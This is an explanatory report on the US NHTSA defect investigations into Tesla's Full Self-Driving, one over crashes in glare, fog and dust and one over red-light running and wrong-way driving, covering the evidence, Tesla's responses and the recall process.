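# The US Investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving: Reduced Visibility (2024) and Traffic Violations (2025)

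## What Full Self-Driving is and how a US defect investigation works

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that Tesla sells for its cars. It steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads, including city streets, while a human driver supervises. Tesla first called it "FSD (Beta)" and now calls it "FSD (Supervised)". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that enforces US vehicle safety law, is investigating FSD in two cases. It opened the first in October 2024 after crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust, including a crash that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It opened the second in October 2025 after reports that cars using FSD had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. Each case covers about three million vehicles, and either could lead to a recall.

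### The system and the driver's part in it

Tesla also has a simpler system, Autopilot, which combines cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the FSD software uses cameras to detect traffic signals and signs, other vehicles, pedestrians and the road, and projects a path for the car based on what they detect. FSD also handles traffic lights, lane changes and turns at intersections.

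FSD uses only cameras to see the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras plus radar to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. It also developed a "degradation detection system" to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. Whether cameras are enough is disputed, and the 2024 investigation is largely about that warning system.

Tesla classifies FSD as Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the system controls both steering and speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in when needed. From Level 3 upward, the system also takes over watching the road, at least in some conditions. FSD does react to red lights and pedestrians, but Tesla classifies it as Level 2 because it does not allow drivers to rely on the system to watch the road. The levels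 are based on who is responsible for what, so a Level 2 car may still be able to do a great deal.

Tesla requires FSD drivers to be fully attentive at all times, and the driver "remains fully responsible" for driving the vehicle and obeying traffic law, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the summary that opened the red-light case. In practice, the driver must notice a mistake as it begins and override the car in time. Tesla describes FSD in a more relaxed tone, saying it "will drive you almost anywhere with your active supervision, requiring minimal intervention", as quoted by Carrier Management.

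NHTSA holds that a Level 2 system can be defective even though the driver is responsible for whatever it does. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed an earlier NHTSA investigation of Autopilot, states that Level 2 systems should support the driver's need to monitor them. It adds that cars with such systems should check the driver's engagement and limit use in ways that suit the system's design and what drivers expect of it. In the red-light case, NHTSA is asking whether some of FSD's maneuvers, when unexpected, "forestall the driver's supervision". On this view, the manufacturer is responsible for making a product that a driver can realistically supervise. Whether people do supervise FSD well is a separate and much-contested question.

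### From complaint to recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation runs these cases and usually starts from incoming reports. Any vehicle owner can send the agency a complaint, which remains an allegation until someone checks it. NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order also requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated system was in use. Four crash reports from Tesla prompted the visibility case, while owner complaints accounted for 44 of the 58 incidents NHTSA counted when it opened the red-light case.

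Crash reports are generally the stronger evidence because the manufacturer holds the car's data, but their value depends on the manufacturer filing them properly. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's compliance with the order after Tesla submitted crash reports late. Tesla said that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. The agency still wanted to know whether earlier reports were missing and whether the ones it had were complete.

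If the reports look serious enough, the office opens a preliminary evaluation. It publishes a two- or three-page summary that lists the alleged defect, the estimated number of vehicles that may have it, and the number of known incidents, injuries and deaths. These early counts are minimums, because nobody outside the company yet knows how many similar incidents are in its files.

During a defect investigation, NHTSA sends the manufacturer an information request, a letter of numbered questions with a due date. In the red-light case, the agency sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) on December 3, 2025. It asked for a list of every vehicle with FSD, the miles those cars had driven with the system on and off, and all complaints, claims, lawsuits and crash reports that might relate to the alleged defect. Investigators can use the mileage to turn a count of incidents into a rate.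 For each crash, Tesla must supply a timeline that begins 30 seconds before the first traffic violation and its view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

Such a letter has legal force. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a set of 24 questions sent to Tesla in the visibility case on July 2, 2026, cites the agency's powers under section 30166 of Title 49 of the US Code. It warns of civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series. NHTSA can extend its deadlines, however. Tesla's answers to the December letter were due on January 19, 2026, but on March 20 the agency gave it until April 17 to finish the crash-by-crash answer, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla may also claim parts of its answers as confidential business information and file a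 redacted version for the public, so outsiders may see little of its replies even though they can read all of NHTSA's questions.

After a preliminary evaluation, the office either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, described the engineering analysis as a stage the agency must go through before it can pursue a recall. This stage is more hands-on. For Autopilot, NHTSA tested cars itself, compared Tesla's system with those of other manufacturers and brought in specialists in human factors, the study of how people use machines. An upgrade means that investigators think the evidence warrants this work, but they have not yet found a defect.

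NHTSA can also close an investigation without ruling out a defect. In April 2026 it closed a preliminary evaluation of a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars remotely, because incidents were few and minor. Electrek reported that the agency expressly declined to find that no defect existed and reserved the right to act later.

Whether an investigation ends in closure or a recall is a legal question. Federal law requires a recall when a vehicle has a safety-related defect, and safety is judged by whether the vehicle's design, construction or performance exposes people to an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. Proof that FSD sometimes makes mistakes is not enough by itself, since every driver-assistance system does. NHTSA has to show that there is a defect and that the resulting risk is unreasonable, and the government carries the burden of proof if the dispute reaches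 a court.

The agency can establish a defect without finding the faulty line of code. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures in use can establish a defect. Failures that result from foreseeable misuse by owners count toward that number, but the manufacturer can defend itself by showing abuse it could not have foreseen. This rule matters for Full Self-Driving because Tesla relies on drivers to catch the system's errors.

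Few cases need to go that far. A manufacturer that concludes its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, notify the owners and fix the defect for free. People call this a voluntary recall, although it often follows months of pressure from the agency. If the manufacturer resists, NHTSA can formally request a recall. According to *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* (Marquette, 2026), if the agency finds a defect and Tesla still refuses, a panel would meet to decide whether the agency needs to force a recall.

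### Why a software update can be a recall

Tesla can repair much of what goes wrong with FSD by sending new software to the cars over the air, so owners may never have to visit a workshop. The law still requires a recall for a safety defect when the repair is a software update, and that update is a recall remedy just as a new brake hose would be. Updates that only improve the product are not recall remedies.

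The two are hard to tell apart. In both information requests, NHTSA asks Tesla whether it intends to file a recall for each software change that may relate to the alleged defect and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds.

In a recall, the company must file a public defect report, send letters to owners and regularly report how many cars have the remedy. NHTSA can later examine whether the remedy works. A company that fixes the same fault in a routine update avoids all of that.

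### Two earlier recalls

Tesla has already recalled FSD over how it behaved at intersections. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), filed on February 15, 2023, covered 362,758 vehicles that had FSD Beta or were about to receive it, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect. *362,000 Tesla vehicles recalled due to self-driving software issue* (Brook-Jones, 2023) reprinted NHTSA's notice, which listed driving straight through an intersection from a turn-only lane among the unsafe behaviors. Fortune (2023) reported that the system also did not always follow speed limits, and that regulators had pressed Tesla into the recall. The remedy was a software update.

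Reports of the same turn-lane behavior helped prompt the investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025. They give the agency a reason to ask what the 2023 remedy achieved, but they do not alone prove that it failed. Tesla has replaced the software many times since, and the new investigation covers nearly eight times as many vehicles as the remedy did.

The Autopilot investigation went through every stage and is the better guide to how such a case can unfold. NHTSA began it in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on June 8, 2022 and then reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated.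 In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard. In another 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road, and in 145 the car left the road on a slippery surface. In at least 13 fatal crashes, foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

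From this the agency concluded that Autopilot did enough of the driving to invite drivers' confidence but too little to keep them attentive. After talks with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles on December 12, 2023, eighteen months after the upgrade. Tesla did not accept the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). In its defect report, however, Tesla conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

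On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed the engineering analysis and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy is adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that at least 20 cars had crashed after receiving the update. When the agency's testers obscured the camera, they found no difference between updated and older cars in when the driver warnings began. Part of the remedy took effect only if owners opted in, and they could undo it afterward. Tesla had also issued later updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why these "were not a part of the recall" (quoted in F&I and Showroom).

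By the end of 2025, the update had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Over-the-air updates deliver a remedy to almost every car, which workshop recalls seldom do, but a high completion rate does not show that the remedy changes what happens on the road.

### The two FSD cases

The Autopilot case was mainly about keeping drivers attentive, while the FSD cases are also about what the car perceives and does. Michael Brooks, head of the nonprofit Center for Auto Safety, told ABC News in 2024 that NHTSA had earlier been "putting the onus on the driver rather than the car". In both FSD cases, the agency still asks whether the driver had enough warning to step in.

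NHTSA upgraded the visibility case to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. The original case covered 2,410,002 vehicles, according to NHTSA's closing summary (2026), and the engineering analysis also covers later model years. The visibility and traffic cases include many of the same vehicles, because both concern cars with FSD, so adding their totals would count many vehicles twice.

| | Reduced visibility | Traffic violations |
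|---|---|---|
| Case number | PE24031, now EA26002 | PE25012 |
| Opened | October 17, 2024; upgraded March 18, 2026 | October 7, 2025 |
| Alleged defect | In reduced visibility, FSD fails to detect that its cameras are impaired and to warn the driver appropriately | With FSD engaged, cars break traffic law, for example by running red lights or driving against the direction of travel |
| Vehicles (estimate) | 3,203,754 | 2,882,566 |
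| Stage | Engineering analysis; answers to the latest information request were due August 12, 2026 | Preliminary evaluation; the extended deadline for Tesla's crash-by-crash answer was April 17, 2026 |

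## The investigation into crashes in glare, fog and dust

### The Arizona crash

Just after 5 p.m. on November 27, 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. According to the police account that KQED published, a Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman who died at the scene. The Tesla was using FSD. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes the death of the woman, Johna Story, as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation technology.

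The sun was low, and Carscoops reported that footage from the car shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead. Bloomberg published the footage in 2025, according to Axios (2025). A police spokesman said the driver was not charged because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*, a post on an Arizona bicycle-law site, points out that the state's crash record nonetheless faults the driver for "speed too fast for conditions". The post argues that any driver, human or machine, has to slow down when the road ahead is not visible. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The parties settled on undisclosed terms, so no court decided how much either defendant was to blame.

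Tesla submitted a crash report to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after the crash. (The agency dates the crash November 28, probably because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Universal Time.) NHTSA does not state in its summaries whether the report was Tesla's first or a revision of an earlier one, so the gap may overstate the delay. The day after submitting the report, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. NHTSA refers to updates that Tesla made "in response to known subject crashes", which suggests that the two events were connected but does not establish what Tesla knew about the weakness before then.

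### What NHTSA set out to examine

NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes, including Story's and another in which an injury was reported. It wanted to know whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, and whether similar crashes had happened and why. It also asked what Tesla had changed in the software, when and why the company had made the changes, and how the company rated their effect on safety.

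NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defines "reduced visibility" narrowly, as conditions the vehicle cannot clear for itself, such as light sources or particles in the air that keep the system from classifying what is ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness generally fall outside the definition because the car has wipers and headlights. The agency called glare, fog and dust "relatively common", which makes it harder to dismiss the crashes as freak events.

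NHTSA has narrowed the alleged defect since it opened the case. In 2024 it alleged that the system failed to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which could include how the car steers and brakes. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety took NHTSA to be alleging that the system could not properly detect hazards whether or not the driver was paying attention, ABC News reported. By March 2026 the agency was alleging that the system failed to detect that its cameras were impaired and to warn the driver. This is easier to test, since investigators can check when an alert came. Tesla could also fix it more easily by improving the warnings without improving what the cameras can see.

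### How degradation detection should work

A camera picks out an object by its contrast with the background. Low sun floods the sensor with light, and fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens, so the outline of a stopped car can fade away. The software then has to recognize that the image is unreliable, which is difficult because a washed-out picture of a blocked lane may look much like a bright picture of an empty one. If the software recognizes the problem, the car must alert the driver, who has to understand the situation and brake or steer.

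In its July 2026 information request, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognize that its view has become obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between an alert and FSD switching itself off. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 95 feet during each second of delay. NHTSA also asked whether the car brakes, slows or steers before handing over control, and which conditions the system cannot recognize at all.

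NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings in which the system warned the driver late or not at all. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla can fairly argue that a driver supervising the car should respond to fog without an alert, since the driver can see it. But glare or a film on the glass may spoil the camera's image, which the driver cannot see, while the view from the driver's seat is still usable. The lack of an alert is then misleading. In 2024 NHTSA also suggested that drivers in the four crashes may not have realized that they had to decide whether conditions suited the system.

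### The case after the 2026 upgrade

When NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it had counted nine incidents, up from four, still with one death and one injury. It learned of seven from crash reports or the press, two from Tesla, and none from owner complaints. The estimated number of vehicles covered rose by about a third because the agency added two model years, so the increase doesn't show that the fault has become more common.

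The agency is also analyzing six more recent incidents that may be related. It had been looking through a larger set of crashes. On December 2, 2025, it asked Tesla for data on 22 crash reports, and on March 3, 2026, it asked for data on eight, according to the subject lines of Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). It is unclear from the letters how many of those crashes involved poor visibility.

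The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labeling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analyzing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. To find a crash in fog, the company needs a record that a crash happened, that FSD was on and that visibility was poor, and a search will miss any crash that lacks one of those labels. NHTSA believes these limits could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. They also make trends hard to interpret, because a rise in known crashes may only mean that Tesla has become better at finding them.

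NHTSA's most far-reaching concern, stated in its opening summary for the engineering analysis, is that the detection system falls short "both as originally deployed and later updated". If the update had solved the problem, NHTSA would mainly need to find out which cars still lacked it. However, there is little evidence about the update. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or to which vehicles, and the summary does not identify a crash in a car that had it. The six recent incidents could provide that evidence if some of those cars had the newer software.

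### Tesla's answers

Little of what Tesla has told NHTSA is public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked the agency to keep the marked parts of the company's first response confidential permanently. It argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) says that a later reply has no public version because Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of it. In a related lawsuit by the Washington Post, a federal judge accepted that Tesla's crash narratives and its hardware and software version data are confidential, as Mealey's reported in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Outsiders therefore know Tesla's technical case mostly from NHTSA's summaries and from what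 executives tell investors.

The most concrete part of that case is a reconstruction of the nine incidents. Tesla's analysis indicated that the update to degradation detection "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla evidently did not identify a likely effect in the other six, and NHTSA does not specify whether Tesla ruled one out or lacked the data to judge. Either way, the analysis gives no reason to think that the update would have helped in most of the known crashes.

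Three in nine is also not the update's success rate. "Affected" could mean that the alert would have come a second sooner and the car would still have crashed. Tesla also estimated the update's effect on these crashes rather than observing it. All nine were failures of the older software, so they don't show how often the new version warns the driver in time, or how often it fails where the old one would have worked. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval around three in nine would run from about 7 to 70 percent. Calculating a success rate would require data on crashes and miles driven with and without the update. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, and for the reduction in crash rate that Tesla expected from each change and the reduction it got.

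Tesla's other technical answer is "direct photon-counting", which it presented on an earnings call in April 2025 as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The general idea is to give the driving software raw light readings from the sensor instead of a processed picture, in which the sun can wash out nearby detail. This could well help if the detail is still in the raw data, but it cannot recover detail that never reached the sensor. Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, concerns glare, so it does not address the crashes in fog and dust.

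A year later an analyst asked Tesla whether the feature required new cameras and whether all cars had it. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, replied that the company had changed the cameras "some months ago" and that NHTSA's filing referred to older vehicles (*FULL TRANSCRIPT*, Alvarez, 2026). He expected to resolve the investigation "in short order". Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, added that recent versions make FSD unavailable when residue or something similar obscures the camera's view. Elon Musk, the chief executive, said that owners have to clean the inside of the windscreen.

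Refusing to switch on with a dirty camera is a sensible safeguard, but it helps less when a car drives into low sun at highway speed. Moravy also did not resolve the analyst's main point. Transport Topics later reported that Tesla had changed the cameras on older vehicles, but in the transcript Moravy did not mention a retrofit. Whether a fix requires new cameras matters for any recall, because Tesla can update the software on millions of cars overnight but cannot replace their cameras that way. NHTSA has now asked which hardware versions can use photon-counting and which already do. Its investigation includes cars up to model year 2026, so not all of them are "older vehicles".

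### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

An older argument, over Tesla's decision to drop radar, underlies the one over warnings. Musk's best-known defense is that people drive with eyesight, so cars can too. On the April 2025 call, as transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he compared cameras and digital neural networks to eyes and biological neural networks and said that "the same strengths and weaknesses will be present". He also argued that Waymo, which operates robotaxis with more sensors, pays far more for each car.

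Musk's better argument is that sensors can disagree. Ordinary automotive radar produces a coarse picture in which a stopped car can be hard to tell from an overhead sign. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera does not, the software has to rely on one of them, and the wrong choice means either a collision or sudden braking on an open road. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*, Musk wrote that vision had become so good "that radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that a car would probably be safer without radar.

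Critics reply that a second type of sensor is valuable because it fails under different conditions. Radar sends out its own radio waves, which sunlight does not drown out and which pass through fog and dust much better than visible light. Nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The Arizona crash illustrates the critics' point, because low sun seems to have impaired the camera and the driver's eyes at the same time, leaving the driver least able to catch the system's mistake when it happened.

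The two sides disagree less in principle than they seem to. Musk conceded in the same messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, replied that it did exist and is now widely available. Neither man gave crash rates for Teslas with and without radar in the same conditions, which would do more to settle the question than their arguments.

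NHTSA can find a defect without deciding whether cameras alone are enough. The defect it alleges is a failure to recognize an impaired view and warn the driver in time, and a car could have or avoid that defect with or without radar. Radar is still relevant, because proof that Tesla's earlier sensors coped better would suggest that a safer design was available. The agency has asked for any validation work Tesla did in poor visibility before and after the 2021 change, and for the distance at which the cars' sensors detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

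### The technical questions of July 2026

The question in the July letter that drew most of the attention concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla gave NHTSA the document during the preliminary evaluation, and the agency now wants the related emails, test records and safety assessments. NHTSA considers the document "particularly relevant" to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The contents are not public. Electrek considers it almost certain that the document contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches what cameras miss, but that is a guess from the title, which doesn't show what the engineers tested or concluded. NHTSA's request does show that investigators who have the document think it is worth pursuing.

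NHTSA also asks how the software decides that its view is impaired. The agency names two versions, a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker", but does not explain in the letter how they differ. For each, it asks for the size of the datasets Tesla used to train and test the software, and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. A detector trained on few examples of dusty roads may perform poorly on such roads even if its average score is high.

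The agency also wants four counts for each version: true positives (the system flagged an impaired view), false positives (it flagged a clear view), true negatives (it did not flag a clear view) and false negatives (it missed an impaired view). A single accuracy figure would not show how often the system makes each kind of error. As an invented example, suppose the cameras are impaired for 1,000 out of every million minutes of driving. A detector that never gives an alert would be right 99.9 percent of the time but useless. A detector that catches 95 percent of the impaired minutes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the clear ones would give 950 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, or more than ten false alerts for every true one.

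False alarms on that scale annoy drivers and teach them to ignore the alert. They can also cause rear-end collisions if the car slows down each time. The usual fix is to raise the threshold, the level of confidence the software needs before it acts, but then it misses more real hazards. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and to describe any trade-offs it observed. The request shows that investigators suspect Tesla may have made the system less sensitive in this way, but nobody has shown publicly that it did.

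In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen can still hear a chime, so the change seems to have made the warning easier to miss. Tesla may have had a defensible reason, such as too many false alarms, and NHTSA has asked for its reasons and for any study of the effect on drivers. The change cannot explain the Arizona crash, which happened the year before.

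For every crash, Tesla must also list the alerts about poor visibility on that drive and sort them into visual alerts, alerts with sound and "non-driver-facing" alerts. An alert that the car recorded internally but never displayed would mean that detection worked but the warning failed. If there was no alert of any kind, the detection itself failed, and louder warnings would not fix that. The letter also includes questions about Tesla's public claims and driver attention.

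On August 6, 2026, NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for eight of the 24 answers to September 23, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). They include the answers on photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the trade-off with false braking. Tesla said it needed more time to locate and compile the material. The answers on the error counts and the change to the alert were still due on August 12. The civil penalties apply to incomplete or inaccurate answers as well as late ones. A search in early December 2026 found no later filing in the case, although NHTSA may have posted documents that search engines had not yet indexed.

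## The investigation into red-light running and wrong-way driving

NHTSA's second investigation concerns cars that broke traffic law with FSD on, mostly at intersections, regardless of visibility. The agency opened it on October 7, 2025 and announced it two days later. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that opened the case, the agency knew of 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

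The case covers every Tesla that has ever had FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. This total appears to include cars whose owners had the system only for a free trial, so it is a poor measure of how much people drive with FSD.

### The reports behind the case

NHTSA sorted most of the reports by what the car did. The first three rows of this table give its counts.

| | Owner complaints | Crash reports | Media reports | Total |
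|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Entering opposing lanes, or turning or trying to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Sum of the three rows | 42 | 12 | 4 | 58 |
| Reports NHTSA had | 44 | 11 | 3 | 58 |

The last two rows both total 58 by coincidence. NHTSA warns that the numbers "are not cumulative", because some complaints alleged more than one kind of failure. The 11 crash reports account for 12 entries, so at least one appears in two rows, as does at least one media report. The 44 complaints account for only 42 entries, so at least two fit none of the three descriptions.

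The 25 red-light reports include complaints that a car failed to stop fully or that its screen showed the wrong color, so not all of them describe a car driving through a red light. The strongest evidence is the six crash reports, in which a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries.

Owner complaints account for three-quarters of the incidents but only three of the 14 crashes. An owner may be wrong about the color of the light or whether FSD was on, and NHTSA had not yet seen Tesla's data for most of these drives. The media reports NHTSA lists are a MotorTrend long-term review, a Business Insider comparison of Tesla with Waymo, and a Forbes test drive. There are fewer turn-lane reports, but they describe behavior that Tesla's 2023 recall of FSD Beta was supposed to fix.

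The count of zero deaths covers only the incidents NHTSA had identified. On July 6, 2025, three months before the case opened, 82-year-old Stephen Field died in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, when a Tesla ran a stop sign and hit his car. Lambert (2026) reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla told NHTSA it had verified that a driver-assistance system was on. The article does not establish whether that system was FSD or Autopilot, which matters because basic Autopilot does not stop for stop signs. No public document links this crash to the investigation.

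### The intersection in Joppa, Maryland

Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA looked into them with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police before it opened the case, and concluded that the problem "may be repeatable".

The United States has hundreds of thousands of intersections with traffic lights, so if FSD made rare mistakes at random, a handful of known incidents would be unlikely to happen at the same one. A cluster suggests that something about the place triggers the error. The lights might be at an odd angle, for example, or Tesla's map might assign a signal to the wrong lane. A cluster also lets investigators drive the same route and watch for the failure. But clusters can also arise because many Tesla owners use the same road or because one incident prompts others to report theirs. NHTSA has not published the number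 of incidents at Joppa or their cause.

Tesla has since "taken action to address the issue at this intersection", according to NHTSA's summary, which does not describe the action. Correcting a map entry may have helped only at that intersection, while changing how the software reads traffic lights could have helped at similar intersections across the country. NHTSA later asked Tesla which version of the map each car had where its incident happened, and what FSD does when the map conflicts with what the cameras detect.

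### How much time the driver has

At least some of the cars in the red-light crashes stopped completely before driving into the intersection. This is relevant to NHTSA's concern that an unexpected maneuver may leave a supervising driver too little time to step in.

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light, and the nearest lane of cross traffic begins 20 feet past the stop line. The car starts gently, gaining 6 feet per second of speed every second. A driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds stops the car about 9 feet past the line, clear of the traffic. A driver who brakes equally hard after 2.5 seconds stops it about 24 feet past the line, with its front in the lane. (These figures are invented, and they assume that hard braking cuts speed by 20 feet per second every second.) A chime one second before the car moved could give the slower driver the same chance to stop in time as the quicker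 one.

When FSD fails to stop for a red light, the driver has little time to intervene. At 45 miles per hour, a driver who brakes normally would begin about 220 feet before the stop line, and one who brakes hard could wait until about 110 feet. The car travels between those two points in roughly 1.7 seconds, and in that time the driver has to decide whether FSD will brake late or not at all.

NHTSA is examining whether the car obeys traffic lights and what information it gives the driver before it acts. Some owners complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. In some of the reported lane changes into oncoming traffic, drivers also seem to have had little notice or opportunity to intervene.

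The evidence for NHTSA's case is mixed. Forty-one of the 44 original complaints involved no crash. In some of those incidents the driver presumably took over in time, and in others the road may have been empty. To show that the system cannot be supervised safely, NHTSA needs to know how often attentive drivers fail to catch these errors, which it cannot determine from the crashes alone.

The cause is also uncertain. 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, reports that investigators suspect the software's decisions rather than its cameras, because a car that stops for a red light has evidently responded to something. NHTSA does not draw that conclusion in its summary, and the car might equally have mistaken the next lane's green arrow for its own signal. The remedy depends on the cause, since better recognition of traffic lights would not help a car that recognizes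 a red light and sets off anyway.

### Railway crossings

In September 2025, senators including Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to investigate FSD at railway crossings because near-collisions were increasing, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a reprint of a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. When NHTSA opened the case the following month, it said it would also consider cars approaching such crossings.

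By December, NHTSA had added crossings to its definition of the alleged defect, which now includes violations or attempted violations of the signals, signs and markings there. NHTSA did not mention crossings when it described the reports it had collected, so it may have added them partly because of the senators' concerns or incidents it expected to find in Tesla's files. Tesla has to state for every incident whether it happened at a crossing.

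Sina also describes a June 2025 incident in Pennsylvania in which a car using FSD drove onto railway tracks. The people inside got out, and a freight train hit the car several minutes later. The article gives no source for this and wrongly says that NHTSA added crossings to its review only in December, so the account needs better confirmation.

### The questions of December 2025

When NHTSA sent Tesla its information request on December 3, 2025, it had 80 reports, 22 more than eight weeks earlier. They consisted of 62 owner complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. The reports are not confirmed violations, and two of them may describe the same event.

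Publicity probably explains part of the increase. The 44 complaints in NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) are spread over about 98,000 reference numbers, while 11 of the 18 complaints added by December fall within a range of about 1,250. If the agency numbers complaints roughly in the order they arrive, many of the new ones came in a burst, as one would expect after a widely reported announcement. The increase is therefore poor evidence that FSD was getting worse, though the complaints themselves may still be accurate.

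NHTSA's letter defines the defect in two parts. FSD may have responded to signals, signs or lane markings in a way that could break the law, or it may have failed to give the driver an accurate, conspicuous and timely indication of its intended behavior. NHTSA could therefore find fault with the warnings even if Tesla persuaded it that the violations were rare.

The timeline for each crash starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It must show what the software perceived, including the state of the traffic light, and whether that was correct. It must also show what the car planned to do, what appeared on the screen, what alerts the car gave, and when the driver steered or braked. Investigators could then distinguish three failures that look the same from outside: the car misread the light, the car read it correctly and went anyway, or the driver pressed the accelerator.

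The timeline must also include how the car had rated the driver's attention and whether it detected hands on the wheel. Tesla must then say whether it thinks an attentive driver could have prevented the violation or crash. If it says no, it concedes that supervision could not have worked, but if it says yes about a crash in which its software had rated the driver as attentive, it has to explain why that driver did not intervene.

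Crashes are a skewed sample for this purpose, because they leave out the drivers who caught the error. NHTSA partly makes up for that by asking for less detailed data on every incident, with or without a crash. These data include the time between the first alert and the violation, and whether the car alerted the driver to take over immediately.

NHTSA also wants all of Tesla's tests and studies related to the alleged defect, including any on how drivers respond to it. It has asked how Tesla decides that a feature is mature enough to lose its "beta" label, and how the company justified releasing beta features for use on public roads.

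### Tesla's requests for more time

Tesla asked for more time on January 12, 2026, a week before its answers were due. According to NHTSA's memo of January 15, Tesla said that it had searched its files for words people might use to describe a traffic violation, that 8,313 of the resulting records still needed review by hand, and that it could process about 300 a day. In the same memo, NHTSA extended the deadline for ten of the 11 answers to February 23.

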